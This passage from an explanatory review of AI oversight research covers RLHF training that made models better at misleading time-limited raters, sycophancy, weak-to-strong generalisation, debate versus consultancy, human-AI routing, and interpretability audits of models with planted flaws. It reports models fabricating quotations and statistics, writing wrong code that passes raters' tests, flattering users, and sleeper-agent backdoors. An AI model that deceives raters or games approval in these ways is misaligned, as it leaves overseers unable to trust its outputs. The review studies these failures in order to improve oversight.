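Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent on QuALITY and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent on APPS, a relative increase of about 60 per cent on both tasks. The paper's abstract gives these increases as "24.1%" and "18.3%", which are percentage points. Wen and colleagues calculated the rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of questions doesn't explain the rise. After the model was trained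 on the task-specific reward, raters choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

Reduced effort does not explain the raters' worse performance either. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY in both conditions, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 per cent of raters got worse, depending on the setting, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

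Training had changed the outputs. On QuALITY, both models fabricated evidence, but the starting model's fabrications were sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model defended one answer throughout and supported it with invented quotations and statistics. On APPS, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote, whereas the starting model's typically failed the first. The trained model's were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which pushed raters to rely on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27 per cent of the benchmark's tests and the starting model's passed 58 per cent, but only the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests.

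For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models improved at the task, and their wrong answers misled people far less. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the other models to mislead people.

They also tried to catch the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Such probes had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. A detector that finds deliberately planted flaws may therefore miss flaws that ordinary training produces.

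The APPS result is weaker evidence about human ratings than the QuALITY results, because the APPS training did not use people's ratings directly. The experiments only used models with about 7 billion parameters. The time limits were also tight, and raters with an hour might well have caught more. But the task-specific reward for QuALITY came from people who had judged without time limits, and the problem still occurred.

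*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how RLHF changed the wording of a model's answers. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of the model's responses got the top rating, an increase of 48 per cent. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means saying something true in order to mislead. The effect is in the same direction as the one Wen and colleagues found, though a count of misleading phrases does not measure how many people would have believed them.

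### Sycophancy and preference data

Raters may also favour an answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of this behaviour. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27 per cent, in the case of Llama 2.

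"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preferences could be responsible for sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic had used in training. A language model labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer.

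They then asked crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, to choose between an answer explaining why a common misconception was wrong and a persuasive answer endorsing it. The workers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model behind Claude 2 had the same weakness, scoring the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their choices. They seem to have made the same kind of mistake as Wen and colleagues' raters, accepting a convincing argument they could not check.

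*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that raters' taste for agreement explains less of models' sycophancy than people had assumed. It points out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. An automated grader, which matched human labels on about 92 per cent of test items, scored how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other 35.5 per cent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 per cent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid.

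Some cases are more worrying than the averages suggest. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable answer in Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points in favour of the less agreeable one in Community Alignment. The result evidently depends on who rates the answers and what developers ask them to judge. The prompt, as well as training, can increase sycophancy. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

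Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied when sycophancy appears during training. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on published copies of three open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from every stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase, nearly 12 points on a test of political and other opinions, came when OLMo 3 was trained on automatically checked answers.

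This fits Sharma and colleagues' observation that the model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of example answers may matter more than raters' preferences. Raters may still have contributed, however. If other chat models wrote some of the example answers, raters' preferences could have entered through those answers. Sharma and colleagues also note that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out, which did not happen. Even where raters didn't cause the sycophancy, their judgements were too weak or inconsistent to remove it.

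### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Most of the raters above could have found the right answer with enough time or a reference book, but people supervising a more capable system might not be able to find it at all. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human supervisor.

They first trained the small model on correct labels for a task. It then labelled new examples, with mistakes, and a much larger model trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

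PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, and the strong model scores 75 per cent after training on the supervisor's labels but would have scored 90 per cent with correct labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor.

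The strong models almost always did better than their weak supervisors. When a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2 labelled examples for GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that a large model has already learned the relevant concepts from its original training, so the labels only have to indicate which concept to use. On chess puzzles, the strong models recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only slightly smaller, but almost none with the smallest supervisors. Recovery was generally weakest, usually about 10%, for predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. This task is the closest to actual oversight, because the reward model does it in RLHF.

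A strong model trained on a supervisor's labels can learn to reproduce the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, simple training on the labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. In their experiments, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned some of the errors. When the gap in ability between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the labels more closely. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports a similar decline in a small experiment with a supervisor that was right 85 per cent of the time. With 75 labels the student stayed near its supervisor's accuracy, with 2,000 it did better, and with 20,000 it did better at first but got worse with further training.

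They reply that errors were harder to copy than expected. Larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to learn them. An added term in the training objective, which rewards the student for confidence in its own prediction even when it contradicts the label, also reduced the copying. On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap between supervisor and student.

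The reply works for the errors of small models, but people's errors may be different. Burns and colleagues expect future models to have a detailed internal picture of how humans behave, which would make "what a person would say" easy to learn. Their models were also trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, and no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability. The remedy is also risky, because a student model that favors its own answers over its supervisor's may be wrong. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines training on safety and helpfulness preferences and warns that strong models can become confidently wrong in the weak model's blind spots.

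Later results still depend heavily on the setting. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when supervisor and student were close in size, which is discouraging for supervising far more capable models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving existing methods on a chat dataset, with small open models as supervisor and student, and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents running Claude then worked on the same problem for five days, which cost about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

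The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that these gains vanished in production. They would have been close to a solution if they had carried over to other models. The article also mentions that the nine agents had access to an evaluation server. Repeated scoring lets a researcher, human or AI, tune a method to one dataset. Calculating a PGR requires correct labels, so people supervising a system on questions they cannot answer would not have these scores.

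### When ratings improve behaviour

Ratings reward good work only to the extent that raters accept it more often than bad work. Suppose raters accept 90 per cent of correct answers and 41 per cent of wrong ones. The second figure is the rate on QuALITY before training with the task-specific reward. Correcting a wrong answer then raises its chance of approval by 49 percentage points. But a more convincing argument for the same wrong answer also raises that chance, and may be easier for the model to produce. Once raters accept 65 per cent of wrong answers, a correction gains only 25 points, so the incentive to be correct has roughly halved. Persuasion helps much less when failure is easy to see. If a robot attempts a backflip and lands on its head, hardly any rater would mistake the fall for a success, so better presentation gains it almost nothing.

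The pattern of raters' errors matters as well as their number. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters would answer at random 10 per cent of the time, and their method still worked because random mistakes don't consistently favour one kind of behaviour. A habit such as trusting precise statistics, or testing programs only on small inputs, favours the same kind of wrong answer every time, and a model can learn to produce such answers.

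How outputs are checked therefore matters more than the subject of the task. Programs are among the easiest outputs to verify, yet rewarding a model for code that passed two simple tests led it to write code that fooled people. Developers cannot detect this from approval ratings, which rise whether the work improves or only looks better. They can detect it by having raters judge outputs already known to be right or wrong, but only if those outputs come from the trained model, because training may have made its errors harder to catch.

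## Judging experiments: people with and without AI help

Judging experiments test how well people judge, usually without training a model on the results. Researchers collect items with known answers, such as factual claims, programs with a known bug or logs of an agent's actions. People judge the items alone or with AI help, and the researchers score their verdicts. Many studies also score an AI system working alone on the same items.

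The AI's own score matters because help can succeed in two ways. Suppose people are right 60 per cent of the time alone and 70 per cent with an AI's advice, while the AI alone is right 80 per cent. The advice has improved people's judgement, but the AI would have done better without them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call an improvement on people alone "augmentation" and an improvement on both people alone and the AI alone "synergy", which is another word for complementarity.

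### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

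The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Cabrera and colleagues, one team in the sample, ran several tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

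In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the sample, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, this arrangement works worst when the AI is better at the task than its overseer, which is the case scalable oversight is meant to handle.

These results don't show that an overseer should leave the AI to itself. The experimenters knew the AI was right 73 per cent of the time because they had an answer key, which overseers often lack. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept augmentation as a sensible goal where full automation is unacceptable for legal, ethical or safety reasons.

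Most of those experiments used older predictive systems rather than chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that included the AI's own score). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may be wrong. Still, the same pattern appeared in both analyses, which used different methods and covered different generations of AI.

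### Critiques

An AI can also help by pointing out flaws and leaving the verdict to the person. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. To get programs with known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed each bug at least some of the time.

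Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the programs, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones in 63 per cent of cases.

To test contractors and CriticGPT together, the researchers filled in the contractor's review with CriticGPT's comments in advance. The contractor could keep, edit or delete them and add new ones. Contractors often deleted comments but added them less often. The teams reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone, which is useful when a programmer would spend an hour on each one. But they caught only about as many real bugs, because contractors usually missed the ones CriticGPT had missed.

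Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critiques with models newer than CriticGPT, but their judges were also AI models. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a longer debate.

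In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer less often once it had a critique to read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and people may behave differently. But a tired code reviewer could make the same mistake by summarising the critic's opinion instead of running the code.

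### Debate and consultancy before human judges

The theorem about debate assumes an idealised judge, so researchers have to test separately whether debate helps people. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. They assign the consultant's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time.

Early experiments gave mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates did not help judges with questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, especially when the debaters were optimised to persuade.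 Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. Part of the gain may therefore have come from debaters quoting the relevant lines rather than exposing bad arguments.

Unlike the experiments above, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people who already had strong opinions. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each participant judged whether a claim was true, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then judged the claim again. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers.

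| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised judges' accuracy by 6.9 points overall, and consultancy lowered it by about 1.3. The paper's abstract reports a 15.2-point improvement from debate among mainstream judges, but this is debate's lead over consultancy, and about half of it arose because consultancy made those judges less accurate. Among sceptics, debate's lead over consultancy was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

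The consultancy sessions show that one good arguer can easily mislead people. Judges who started with the right answer switched 51 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. The truth had some advantage, since judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the right one.

Carro and colleagues ran a similar test on ten topics in science and technology that few people know well. They balanced the 507 participants so that roughly half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate (p = 0.028). With a consultant instead, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that chance could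 easily explain.

The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6 per cent accuracy is a weak basis for a safety decision when chance is 50 per cent. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. A group of judges using weighted voting did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different statement on the same general topic. For example, a judge who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. The paper describes this as the benefit transferring to related topics, but the result gives no evidence of transfer because its p-value is 1.0, the highest possible. A p-value is the probability of a difference at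 least this large if debate had no effect.

### Can AI judges replace people?

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use AI judges instead. The two studies seem to disagree about how well this works. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the personal profiles and beliefs of human participants. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for people and 69.8 per cent for AI judges without a profile. Rahman and colleagues see the judges with profiles as possible supervisors for advanced models. But Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though chance might explain that fall.

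The disagreement is smaller than it looks because one comparison measures judges' accuracy and the other measures how much debate improves it. In Carro and colleagues' study, both of those models were far more accurate before reading anything than people were afterwards, probably because the models already knew many of the answers. They can judge questions about supersonic aircraft well, but that is weak evidence of how they would judge a claim whose truth they don't know, made by a more capable system. Human participants with no background in a topic are closer to that situation, and debate did help them. Neither study justifies removing people from the process, though Rahman and colleagues' results do suggest using AI judges alongside people on questions where somebody can check the AI judges' accuracy.

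### When people know what the model thinks

A consultant that is wrong half the time is unrealistic. In practice, an overseer usually knows which answer the model favours and that the model is usually right, so she may look for reasons to agree with it. Automation bias can lead her to believe the model's answer, and confirmation bias can then lead her to favour information that supports it.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In one study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half the participants first had to read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments made no difference to accuracy overall, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong.

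Help in judging the model's errors may matter more for oversight than the average effect suggests. If an overseer already accepts most of what a model produces, the remaining danger is the wrong answers she accepts. But the result also implies that the same procedure did little or nothing to help people judge the model's correct answers, and may have led them to reject some of them.

In their other study, participants read a long answer from the model and could check it online. Afterward, they were more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Letting overseers look things up therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check, because they may search for the claim they just read and stop at the first page that agrees.

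### Errors that people and models do not share

If people and a model fail on different items, choosing between their answers item by item could be more accurate than relying on either alone. A router is a rule that makes this choice without knowing which answer is right. The simplest kind uses the model's answer when the model's confidence is high and a person's answer when it is low.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind improved on an AI fact-checker's accuracy by using people's verdicts where the AI was least confident. They used 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers, each labelled accurate or inaccurate. The fact-checker, which could search the web, judged 87.7 per cent correctly, and the majority vote of several human raters was correct for 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident,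 it was right 60.5 per cent of the time and people were right 71.3 per cent. Using people's verdicts for those sentences gained about 30 correct answers and raised the total to 89.3 per cent.

The rule worked because the fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and because people did better than the fact-checker on the cases that were hard for it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect on 1,886 questions about facts, long texts, expert knowledge and deception. They left out one dataset on which the model, GPT-5-mini, was almost always right. On the test questions from the remaining datasets, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time and people were right 49.9 per cent of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3 per cent, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone, which Xu and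 colleagues say their study was too small to detect.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even a perfect router could not have added more than that to the model's accuracy. The actual router achieved very little of this gain, because GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception tasks, where a confidence rule would be most useful to an overseer, its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. People noticed signs familiar from everyday fraud on these tasks, while the model was better at spotting sabotage hidden in routine technical work.

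### Opportunity and risk

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study with 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items included unsafe plans by AI agents, lies by chatbots, biased answers and factual claims. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters and used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer to each item.

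They define the opportunity as the share of all items on which people are right and the model is wrong, so using the human answer would correct an error. The risk is the share on which people are wrong and the model is right, so using the human answer would introduce an error. The four possible outcomes for people working alone and the model Claude Sonnet were as follows.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
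|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect router would be right whenever either source was right, which is 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 per cent of the time. Its gain over the better source is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 12.7 points. If people were never right when the model was wrong, or the model was never right when people were wrong, choosing between them would gain nothing.

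People's errors were also less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). This suggests that a human reviewer adds more new information than a second model of similar ability would. But Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which models did badly, since a nearly perfect model leaves little to correct. Reviewers would have fewer errors to correct on an ordinary mix of work.

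They also could not capture the 12.7-point opportunity. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better single source. The opportunity is real, but so far nobody knows how to tell in advance which items it would come from.

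### How assistance changed people's corrections

Shi and colleagues also gave raters help from a model. In one condition, raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. A company that looked only at this average would conclude the help was harmless.

With AI help, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on items that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right. The following table converts these percentages into counts for a batch of 1,000 items.

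| Correct human answers | Model right (653 items) | Model wrong (347 items) | Total (1,000 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People with three suggested answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

With assistance, people gave 48 more correct answers where the model was already right and 56 fewer where it was wrong. The extra correct answers were of little use to anyone who also had the model's answer, while the lost ones were corrections that only people could have supplied. As a result, the opportunity fell from 12.7 to about 7.1 per cent, and the ceiling for a perfect router fell from 78.0 to about 72.4 per cent.

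The other form of help broke each task into parts, and Gemini filled in those it was confident about. This raised people's overall accuracy to 64.5 per cent but lowered their accuracy on Gemini's errors from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent, making them less useful as a check. Raters were meant to do the uncertain parts themselves, but on one dataset Gemini filled in 96 per cent of all the parts. When shown detailed plans for unsafe actions by an AI agent, people without help recognised 89.7 per cent as unsafe, compared with 81.2 per cent when they saw suggested answers and 84.9 per cent when they saw the task broken into parts.

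Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons between conditions as observational. The comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the change, and differences between the raters or sessions might explain some of it. The advice was also not identical to the answers the researchers used to score the model. On two datasets, the scored model could search the web but the assistant could not. On one of these, a set of factual questions, people's accuracy was 26.3 points lower with suggested answers, perhaps because the suggestions were poor.

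Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern on 122 questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The advice did not make people worse at catching errors, but there is no good evidence that it made them better. The studies by Jain, Xu and Shi and their colleagues share an author, Rishub Jain, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

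### Collecting human judgements first

If advice pulls people towards the model's mistakes, one remedy is to ask for their judgement before they see the advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined one way to do this, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

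Suppose people are right 70 per cent of the time, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When the first person and the AI disagree, a second person chooses between their answers. The first person and the AI are both right in 56 per cent of cases. Only the AI is right in another 24 per cent, and the second person sides with it 70 per cent of the time, which adds 16.8 points. Only the first person is right in 14 per cent, and the second person's choice adds 9.8 points. The total is 82.6 per cent, slightly better than the AI alone. If people were right only 60 per cent of the time, the total would be 74.4 per cent, which is worse than the AI alone.

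Berger and colleagues compared this method with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, fake video detection and rearrest prediction. They recombined more than 41,000 judgements that people had made with or without advice. The method was more accurate than AI advice in every dataset, and 4.45 points more accurate when they pooled the results. A second person had to break the tie in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

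The tree did 10.4 points better than advice when the AI was right, because people who disagreed with correct advice accepted it only 34 per cent of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI 71 per cent of the time. The tree did 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong, but it still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. For an overseer whose main job is to catch the AI's errors, the tree could be worse than advice.

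The loss came from the voting rule. On the AI's errors, people who had seen no advice were more accurate than either the tree or people with advice. In every 100 cases, the AI was wrong in about 23, and an unaided person disagreed with it in about 13 of those. Flagging every case where one unaided person disagreed with the AI would have caught over half of its errors, along with 21 cases where it was right. A company could send those 34 cases to someone with time to investigate, instead of settling them by a vote. Berger and colleagues did not test this, but they report that people whose initial choice was right kept it 80 per cent of the time when the AI's advice was wrong. Overseers who decide before seeing the advice may therefore keep most of their correct answers when the AI is wrong. Shi and colleagues recommend testing that procedure on model answers that are confident but wrong.

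### When help improved judgement

AI help worked best when people knew something that the model didn't. In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone, which many researchers took as a hopeful sign for scalable oversight. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who continued past one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't. That strategy is sensible, but it helps less as models learn more of what people know.

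Showing people evidence without a verdict also helped. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of assistance on the sentences where their fact-checker was unsure. Raters relied too much on the fact-checker when they saw its verdict, explanation or confidence. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better where the fact-checker was right and no worse where it was wrong. With this help, the combined system scored 91.3 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for the fact-checker alone.

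Splitting a task into parts helped only if the parts still covered what people had to judge. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each item into smaller questions and send the uncertain ones to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages but did not rise on the deception tasks. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be hiding something, the model wrote questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the AI was being deceptive.

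People may learn when to trust a system if they get feedback on whether their answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 of 74 papers included conditions with feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but never learned the correct answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), though the estimate is uncertain and no study had varied the feedback deliberately. Overseers of advanced systems may rarely get feedback, but a company can mix in practice cases with known answers.

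Such practice could also show whether people trust the system too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people the verdicts of a supposed lie detector on written statements. The more confident the verdict, the more people departed from it, especially if it accused the writer of lying. Their changes never made the verdicts more accurate and sometimes made them less accurate. The writers were human, so people might react differently when a detector accuses an AI of lying. If they don't, they could reject an accurate detector's verdicts because they find the accusation too severe.

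The best form of help can also change as people gain experience. The raters in Jain and colleagues' experiments got better at judging unaided with practice. Search results and quotations then stopped helping them, and some of the more directive kinds of help made their judgments worse. A company that tests its review tools on new staff would therefore need to retest the tools a few months later.

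## Audits of models with planted behaviours: do interpretability tools help?

People in the judging experiments were given a particular output to judge. An auditor examining a whole model before release doesn't know which output to look at, or whether anything is wrong. The model might give sound advice on a thousand topics and slanted advice on one. Interpretability tools could help if the model's activations point to that topic before the auditor thinks to ask about it.

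To test whether interpretability tools help, researchers need models with known faults. They train a flaw, called a planted behaviour, into a model and give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is. The auditor searches for it with and without a given tool, and the difference in success rate measures the tool's value. If an auditor finds the flaw in 7 of 20 models by chatting with them and in 10 of 20 with a tool, the tool has added 15 percentage points. If the auditor had found 12 by chatting alone and 10 with the tool, the tool would have lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points.

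### How the tools work

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of activations for every token, written as h in the formulas below. The list is typically thousands of numbers long. Nobody can read it directly, and interpretability tools differ in how they turn it into something an auditor can use.

A linear probe looks for one property chosen in advance. Researchers collect activations from texts they have labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit a set of weights that predicts the label. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the formula as

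ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W holds the weights, b is a constant and g turns the sum into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property, g can be 1 / (1 + e^−x). Suppose there are only three activations, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2. The sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the probe puts the chance of deception at 67 per cent. The auditor sees a score like this for each answer or each token.

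A probe can only find what its makers thought to label. A high score also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues explain that the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies deception in the labelled texts, or information that later layers don't use. One check is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

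A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites h as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of "features":

z = σ(W_in h + b_in), ĥ = W_out z

Here z lists how strongly each feature is present, σ is usually a function that sets negative values to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The dictionary is several times longer than h, but training pushes most of z to zero by minimising

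‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths. Suppose λ is 0.1, and adding one more feature at strength 1 would reduce the squared error by 0.05. The penalty would rise by 0.1, so the total loss is lower without that feature.

Another language model then reads the texts that activate each feature most and writes a label for it. The auditor sees these labels beside the tokens of a text. The labels aren't always reliable, because several features can stand for one concept and a specific feature can activate in place of a general one that also applies. In a poorly tuned dictionary, 10 to 50 per cent of the features may never activate.

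The logit lens uses part of the model itself. At the end of its computation, a model multiplies the last layer's activations by a matrix, W_U, to get a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer:

scores = W_U h

The auditor sees the words the model would be most likely to output if it stopped at a given layer. If "Moscow" ranked high halfway through an answer about grain prices, that would be worth following up. But the words can be misleading, because earlier layers may store information in a form that W_U doesn't decode correctly.

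Steering changes a model's activations instead of only reading them. Researchers take two contrasting prompts, for example one that leads to an honest answer and one that leads to a dishonest one, and subtract one set of activations from the other to get a steering vector v. While the model writes, they replace its activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The auditor asks a question and sees the normal and steered answers side by side.

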